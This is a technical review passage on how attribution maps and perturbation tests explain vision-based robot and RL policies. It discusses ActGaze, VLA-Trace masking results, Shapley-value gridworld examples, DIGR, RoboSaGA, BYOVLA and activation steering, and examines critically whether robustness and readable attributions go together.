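The left side is the rise in error, and the right side is the average squared change in the prediction. Hiding information from an ideal policy therefore never improves its actions on average, and any change in those actions raises the average error.

Real policies don't meet the conditions of the proof, which requires a second ideal predictor that works without the region. *ActGaze* instead runs the same frozen policy on a masked or blurred image. According to the paper, the strangeness of these images may affect the scores, which estimate relative relevance rather than strong causal effects.

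To limit this problem, the method compares regions only with each other. At each training step, it blurs two small blocks in every camera view and turns their scores into relative weights. It also masks whole views to determine each camera's weight. A small network learns to predict these weights from the clean image. The method then trains π0.5 further, with an extra penalty when its attention differs from the predicted weights.

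This raised success from 77.0% to 91.5% on four real-robot tasks that require very precise movements. Each rate comes from 200 trials, so the gain of 14.5 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The share of the policy's attention that fell on regions people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. The interventions therefore seem to identify useful regions, at least on average.

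The gain might come merely from more concentrated attention, so it doesn't prove that the individual scores are accurate. The paper's ablation doesn't rule out that explanation. Removing the interventions lowered success on two of the tasks from 92.5% to 37.5%, but the ablated version trained the policy's attention towards an almost uniform map. This probably damaged the policy, since the original π0.5 succeeded in 81% of trials on the same two tasks in the main comparison. A concentrated but uninformative map would be a better control.

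The original policy's success rate on LEGO trials also varied between experiments, from 88% in the main comparison to 78% in a later test of repeated training, so a difference of a few points on a single task means little.

### Letting the robot act on altered images

Altering the input can directly harm the task when the policy acts on the altered version. This matters for methods such as BYOVLA, which edits distracting parts of the image while the robot is working. The broadest evidence comes from *VLA-Trace*, which covered the target object, the gripper, the rest of the robot or the background in every camera view during simulated LIBERO episodes. It left the instruction and the simulator unchanged.

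The paper used three ways of filling a region. Painting it in the colour of its surroundings hides both its outline and its appearance. A black patch hides the texture but can preserve the silhouette, and a mosaic also leaves some coarse detail. The table shows the average drop in success rate over the four suites, in percentage points, for background colour, black and mosaic in that order.

| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
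|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (success rate) | 86.6% | 69.5% | 96.2% |
| Target object | 76 / 46 / 29 | 48 / 16 / 14 | 60 / 47 / 18 |
| Gripper | 53 / 7 / 12 | 52 / 9 / 35 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Robot without gripper | 7 / 5 / 3 | 47 / 48 / 40 | 5 / 4 / 2 |
| Whole robot | 56 / 14 / 19 | 69 / 66 / 67 | 18 / 9 / 4 |
| Background | not tested / 25 / 8 | not tested / 30 / 3 | not tested / 27 / 5 |

The percentages are consistent with 500 episodes per suite for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT and 300 for OpenVLA, so sampling error can't explain the large differences. Hiding the target object clearly disrupts actions that would have succeeded. The three models also depend on different visual information. OpenVLA almost always fails without a view of the robot, while OpenVLA-OFT performs nearly as well without a view of the gripper.

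What fills a masked region can matter as much as which region is masked. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 95.6% of unaltered episodes and 97.4% with the gripper blacked out, but only 3.2% when the gripper was filled with the colour of its surroundings. This could be because blacking out the gripper leaves a silhouette that still shows where it is.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, however. When the entire robot was coloured to match its surroundings, π0.5 succeeded in 26.4% of LIBERO-Object episodes. This was much better than when only the gripper was hidden, although the policy had less information. An image of an arm without a gripper may be stranger than one with no arm at all. This comparison is the clearest sign in these results that an intervention can measure the policy's reaction to an odd image as well as its reliance on the hidden region.

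Hiding the target didn't always stop the robot from finding it. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 57.0% of episodes when the target was painted over in the background colour, and another model, X-VLA, succeeded in 94.2%. The masks covered the target in every camera view, so the policies couldn't have relied on an unmasked view. They may have learned where the objects usually are, or the painted patch may have left a visible trace.

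Averages over a suite can hide very different effects on individual tasks. With a black background, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks ranged from 2% to 100%. The background in this test also includes surfaces such as the table, so the drops in success don't necessarily mean that the policies depend on nuisance regions.

The small losses in the table are also hard to interpret because π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long with unaltered inputs was 75.0% in this experiment but 93.5% in the same paper's attention experiment. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is much larger than the 3 to 7 points lost when most of the robot was hidden.

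### When a different action does no harm

A feature can determine which action a policy chooses without affecting how well the policy performs. Beechey and colleagues give the example of an agent at a junction where the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things that an attribution can explain: behaviour (the choice of action), outcomes (the consequences of that action, such as the reward) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). It uses Shapley values for all three. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result among the players who produced it. Here, the features are the players.

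Let v(C) be the result when the policy has only the features in the set C. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This is the average gain from revealing feature i, taken over all the orders in which someone could reveal the features. The values add up to the total gain from revealing everything, and a feature that never changes the result gets zero.

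An agent's behaviour can change without changing the outcome, as in a gridworld with two rows of two squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the top right, and the only moves are north and east. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. A light stays on or off for the whole episode, with equal probability. The agent goes north first if the light is on and east first if it is off, then takes the other move to reach the goal. Both routes take two moves, so the return (the total reward) is 8 either way.

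We now hide the light, the agent's position, or both throughout the episode. To get the probability of each move, we average the agent's usual probabilities over the situations that fit what it can still observe, weighting each situation by how often the agent normally encounters it. The middle column refers to the starting square with the light on.

| Information available | Chance of going north first | Average return |
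|---|---|---|
| Light and position | 1 | 8 |
| Position only | 0.5 | 8 |
| Light only | 0.5 | 7 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 7 |

Without the light, the agent picks one of the two routes at random and still reaches the goal in two moves. Without its position, it can't tell whether it has already gone north or east, so it hits a wall half the time after the first move and needs three moves on average.

For behaviour, the Shapley value of the light is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the value of position is also 0.25. For the return, the light has a value of 0 and position has a value of 1. A one-step probe of the starting square would correctly mark the light as important, because the action depends on it, but a policy does not need the light to do well.

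The third target, the agent's predictions, can depend on a feature that affects neither its behaviour nor its return. In a gridworld by Beechey and colleagues, the best action is always north, so hiding either coordinate changes neither what the agent does nor the return it gets. The agent's estimate of its future reward is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. With both coordinates hidden, the average estimate is 8.5, and revealing that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8. The vertical coordinate therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5, although the agent doesn't need it to choose its action. The Atari maps based on the drop in a Q-value have the same limitation.

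We can do a small calculation of this kind for a robot using the success rates from *VLA-Trace*. We treat the gripper and the rest of the robot as two features and keep everything else visible. We then divide the drop in success rate from hiding both features between them, in percentage points.

| Model and filling | Loss from hiding both | Share of the gripper | Share of the rest of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
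| π0.5, background colour | 56 | 51 | 5 |
| π0.5, black | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenVLA, background colour | 69 | 38 | 32 |
| OpenVLA, black | 66 | 13 | 53 |

For OpenVLA, the gripper gets the larger share with one filling and by far the smaller share with the other. Shapley values prevent double counting when features overlap, but the shares still depend on the filling.

A full calculation would also require many episodes, because each combination of hidden features must be tested separately. Four features (the target object, the gripper, the rest of the robot and the background) give 16 combinations. At 2,000 episodes each, that is 32,000 episodes per filling, about as many as *VLA-Trace* appears to have run for π0.5 in its whole masking experiment.

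## Do policies that withstand noise give better attributions?

The evidence is mixed on whether policies that withstand noise give better attributions, and much of it comes from disturbances other than Gaussian noise. One would expect robustness and better attributions to go together, because a policy that ignores the wall behind the robot should act well when the wall is noisy, and its attribution map should leave the wall dark.

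For a linear policy, a gradient map and the effect of noise both depend only on the weights, but combine them differently. Suppose a policy gives 100 task-relevant pixels a weight of 0.05 each and 10,000 background pixels a weight of 0.001 each. We compare it with a policy whose background weights are zero.

| | Background's share of the gradient map | Typical change in the action, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 | Largest change if every pixel shifts by 0.01 |
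|---|---|---|---|
| With background weights | 67% | 0.051 | 0.15 |
| Without them | 0% | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Removing the background weights completely cleans up the attribution map and cuts the worst-case change in the action by two thirds. But Gaussian noise still changes the action almost as much as before, because the small random effects of noise in the background already mostly cancelled out.

The policy that is more sensitive to noise can even have the neater map. If one policy reads a single pixel and another averages 100 pixels, the first policy's map is one bright dot and the second's is spread faintly across all 100, but noise changes the first policy's action ten times as much.

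### Training a policy for clean gradient maps

The best evidence for the expectation comes from game and driving agents. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) wanted maps as readable as blur maps but much faster to compute. In their driving task, a new camera image arrived every 0.05 seconds. A blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, and about 19 more images arrived in that time. A gradient map took 0.002 seconds but was hard to read.

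Their method, DIGR, starts with a finished policy, the teacher, and trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities. This is called policy distillation. The training also penalises the student's gradients wherever the teacher's blur map is dark. For one image, the loss is

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ [Pᵢ ≤ λ] · Gᵢ + α · KL(teacher, student)

Pᵢ is the teacher's blur score at pixel i, and Gᵢ is the student's gradient score there. Each map is divided by its own highest score, so both run from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the blur score is at or below the threshold λ = 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets the importance of copying the teacher relative to cleaning up the map.

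For example, four pixels might have blur scores of 1, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.02, and gradient scores of 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the last two are below the threshold, so the penalty is (0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2. The student can reduce the penalty by responding less to those two pixels.

The student could also reduce the penalty by responding more to the first pixel, because the scores are relative. Doubling that pixel's gradient halves all the other scores and lowers the penalty to 0.1. The map looks cleaner, but the sum of squared gradients rises from 1.7 to 4.7, which makes the policy more sensitive to Gaussian noise. The distillation term limits this by keeping the student's outputs close to the teacher's, but nothing in the loss directly rewards a smaller response to noise.

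Xing and colleagues tested the method on Breakout, the driving task and a small grid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object. The students' rewards were similar to the teachers' in all three. They measured map quality on 10,000 states of the grid game, counting the agent and the target as important and the empty tiles as unimportant. AUC is presumably the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one.

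| Policy and map | Total score on agent and target | Total score on empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Original, blur | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Original, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| DIGR student, plain gradient | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The student's gradient map is clearly better than the teacher's. However, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, had nearly the same AUC when applied to the teacher. Most of the improvement could therefore be had by changing the attribution method instead of the policy.

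The test also leaves out the two distractor objects and the walls because their influence on the right move is uncertain, even though these are the features one would most like the policy to ignore. An empty tile is an easy case, and the training targeted it directly, since blurring a plain tile changes nothing and so leaves the teacher's map dark there.

Xing and colleagues tested robustness with four adversarial attacks on the image. In the grid game and the driving task, the students withstood all four much better than the original policies did. Distillation alone helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from the gradient penalty.

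This supports the expectation for adversarial changes, but the experiments didn't include Gaussian noise. In the linear example, removing the background weights helped a great deal against the worst case but hardly at all against random noise. All four attacks also use gradients to find harmful changes. Training altered those gradients, so the attacks may have become worse at finding harmful changes that still exist. An attack that doesn't use gradients would test this.

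### More robust policies with less readable maps

Robot policies provide some evidence against the expectation. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. (The newest work it cites is from 2023, so the experiments may be older than its date suggests.) Its method, RoboSaGA, uses attribution maps during training to decide which parts of an image it can safely alter.

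RoboSaGA mixes a training image x with an unrelated image x₀, such as a street photograph or a checkerboard:

x* = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ x₀

The attribution map s runs from 0 to 1, but the method caps it at 0.8, so even the highest-scoring pixel gets 20% of its value from the unrelated image. A jar pixel with a brightness of 0.80 and the highest score, mixed with an unrelated pixel of 0.10, becomes 0.66, which is still fairly bright. A wall pixel with a brightness of 0.20 and a score of 0.1, mixed with an unrelated pixel of 0.90, becomes 0.83, so almost nothing of the wall remains. The demonstrated action stays the same, so the policy learns to ignore the wall.

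The maps come from FullGrad, a gradient method that also accounts for the network's bias terms. They show what affects the image encoder's features rather than the action. The training method alters half of the demonstrations in each batch and recomputes only a tenth of the maps each time, because computing them takes longer than training.

Zhuang and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on four simulated tasks. All three receive images and the robot's state. BC-MLP sees only the current images, BC-RNN has a memory, and Diffusion Policy also receives recent observations. With new backgrounds or distractor objects in the scene, the average success rate was 24% after ordinary training with random cropping, 60% when they mixed in unrelated images at a constant 50%, and 70% with RoboSaGA. On a real robot, the rates were 14%, 67% and 80%.

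The extra 10 to 13 points suggest that the maps contain useful information about which pixels to protect. But RoboSaGA also replaces low-scoring regions much more heavily than the constant mixture, and stronger alteration alone could help. Training with maps taken from the wrong images would distinguish between the two explanations.

The finding most relevant to readable maps concerns Transport, a task in which two arms move a hammer from one bin to another. The table gives success rates with random cropping first, then with RoboSaGA.

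| Policy | Original scene | New backgrounds | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 49% / 46% | 0% / 5% | 21% / 34% |
| BC-RNN | 61% / 57% | 0% / 20% | 24% / 41% |
| Diffusion Policy | 91% / 89% | 0% / 58% | 44% / 65% |

BC-MLP's maps made the most sense to people. For example, its left wrist camera's map highlighted the handle of the lid that the arm had to lift. The other two policies' maps often highlighted things a person would consider trivial, yet both policies performed better with new backgrounds. BC-MLP was also worse in the original scene, but this doesn't explain the difference, because with RoboSaGA it kept 11% of its original success rate when the background changed, compared with 35% for BC-RNN and 65% for Diffusion Policy.

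Zhuang and colleagues also write that no augmentation method improved BC-MLP on Transport. That is roughly true for backgrounds, but their own figures show a gain from 21% to 34% with distractors and from 7% to 49% under changed lighting.

This is weak evidence against the expectation, because it rests on readability judged by eye in three chosen examples. The policies compared also have different architectures. A policy with a memory may not need to use the lid handle in the current images if the handle appeared in earlier ones, so its map can be accurate and still look odd. BC-MLP has to get everything from the current images, so its map tends to match what a person would look at.

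The scaling of the maps could also make them harder to interpret. RoboSaGA normalises each camera's map separately, so a camera that contributes nothing to the action can still have bright spots. Zhuang and colleagues indeed describe the focus of BC-MLP's right wrist camera as random. The examples show that a policy with a readable map isn't necessarily robust, but not whether making a particular policy more robust would improve or spoil its maps.

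### Using a perturbation test to edit the image

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) reverses the question by using attributions to make an existing policy more robust. Its method, BYOVLA, changes the image before the policy acts on it, without changing the policy's weights.

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, lists the objects and backgrounds in the first image that don't matter for the task.
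2. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each.
3. The program perturbs one of these regions, using blur for objects and Gaussian noise for backgrounds, and runs the policy again.
4. If the predicted movement of the robot's hand changes by at least a threshold τ, the program edits the region. It removes an object by filling in what might be behind it, and it repaints a background in a neutral colour.

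The change is the average distance between the two predicted hand movements, ignoring rotation and the gripper, so the threshold τ is a length. To set the threshold, Hancock and colleagues blurred irrelevant objects in 60 recorded scenes. A quarter of the changes were larger than about 5 mm. After a few trials in their own toy kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 2 mm for objects and used 1 mm for backgrounds.

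The paper uses noise for backgrounds because blur barely changed the actions there, as one would expect for a plain surface. It gives this noise as N(0, √0.075). On a scale from 0 to 1, σ is 0.27 if the second number is a standard deviation and 0.52 if it is a variance.

Octo, one of the two policies tested with BYOVLA, varies its actions randomly, and this variation alone can exceed the threshold for removing an object. BYOVLA samples five action sequences for each of the two images it compares, then averages the distances between the two sets. If the sets use independent random numbers, a random spread of only 0.9 mm in each direction would give an average distance of 2 mm, enough to mark every object for removal. Taking more samples wouldn't lower this average, because BYOVLA averages distances instead of actions. OpenVLA, the other policy, is deterministic and avoids this problem.

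Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without distractors. Adding five irrelevant objects cut this rate by 40%, presumably percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it. Removing every irrelevant object without testing whether Octo was sensitive to it did not restore the rate, and neither did choosing which objects to remove with GradCAM, a gradient-based method. When the background was changed, BYOVLA raised Octo's success rate by about 25%. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot in every trial in the clean scene. Distractions lowered its success rate by 40 points, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of them.

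The Octo result is a useful check on the attributions, because removing the regions they selected improved real behaviour. But for OpenVLA, editing every irrelevant region worked about as well, so the sensitivity test added little. The samples were also small, with 30 trials for Octo with distractor objects and 15 for most other results. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training data contained distractors, so an image without any was unlike those it was trained on.

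*RobustVLA* later tested BYOVLA on π0 in simulation, using several kinds of image corruption.

| Corruption | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.2% | −0.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 70 of 255 | 51.4% | 58.7% | +7.3 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 43.1% | +22.3 |
| Blur | 93.7% | 95.2% | +1.5 |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.2% | −7.5 |
| Rotation | 73.3% | 77.7% | +4.4 |
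| Shift | 74.6% | 70.4% | −4.2 |

The average gain over the six corruptions was 4.0 points, but nearly all of it came from dead pixels. The average over the other five was 0.3 points. With irrelevant objects in the scene, the case BYOVLA was designed for, π0's success rose only from 93.1% to 93.7%, though it had little room to improve.

A modest gain under Gaussian noise makes sense because BYOVLA removes the noise on a wall it repaints but leaves the noise on the jar and the gripper. The noise may also affect the test that selects which objects to remove. Blurring an object smooths away the noise on it, so a plain object can exceed the threshold even if blurring it would have had no effect in a clean image. *RobustVLA* doesn't report which regions BYOVLA edited, so the 7.3-point gain doesn't show that BYOVLA's attributions were correct under noise.

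BYOVLA is also slow, at roughly nine minutes per episode. That is 50.6 times as long as *RobustVLA*'s own method, which trains the policy on disturbed inputs and actions and took about 11 seconds. The trained policy succeeded in 93.8% of episodes under the same Gaussian noise. It is therefore a good candidate for testing whether robustness improves attributions, but *RobustVLA* measures success rates, not attribution maps.

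### Steering the network's activations

A policy can also become more robust without any change to its weights or its input. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, did this with world action models, which predict future video along with the robot's actions. They ran a model on pairs of clean and noisy images and recorded its activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute. Subtracting the noisy activations from the clean ones and averaging over many pairs gives a vector d that points from "noisy" to "clean". While the robot works, the method adds this vector to the activations h:

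h → h + γ · d

The steering strength γ sets the size of the push. Each layer has its own vector, which does not change with the camera image. For the Cosmos-Policy model, Hong and colleagues computed the vectors from one task and applied them to five tasks with noisy camera images, including the original task.

| Steering strength γ | Mean success under noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.05 | 50.8% |
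| 0.075 | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% |
| 0.15 | 32.6% |
| 0.2 | 0% |

With 30 trials per task, the gain of about 41 points is far too large to be due to chance. But the useful range is narrow, and doubling the best strength made the robot fail every time. The best strength also depends on the task. When the strength rose from 0.1 to 0.15, one task stayed at 80% while another fell from 77% to 13%. The 67.4% figure is probably a little optimistic, because the same trials appear to have been used both to choose the best strength and to report the result.

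A second method, WA-LQR, measures how far the current activations are from the desired value along the clean direction and corrects only the difference. It reached 58.7% on the same tasks. On another model, LingBot-VA, the fixed push lowered success under noise from 59% to 38%, while WA-LQR left it roughly unchanged at 56%. Steering generally helped more in models and tasks where clean and noisy activations were easier to separate, and they were much harder to separate in LingBot-VA.

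Hong and colleagues measured success rates and the separation of activations, but they didn't compare attribution maps with and without steering. The higher success rate doesn't by itself show whether the maps changed. In a linear policy, for example, adding a fixed vector to a hidden layer shifts every action by the same amount, so the difference between the actions on the clean and the blurred image stays the same, and so does every attribution score.

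On a dark background, clipped noise of σ = 0.25 raises the average action of the policy that averages 100 pixels from 0.20 to 0.23. Steering could subtract the extra 0.03, making the actions more accurate without changing the attribution map. A neural network isn't linear, so steering could make its maps better or worse, and the only way to find out is to compute them.
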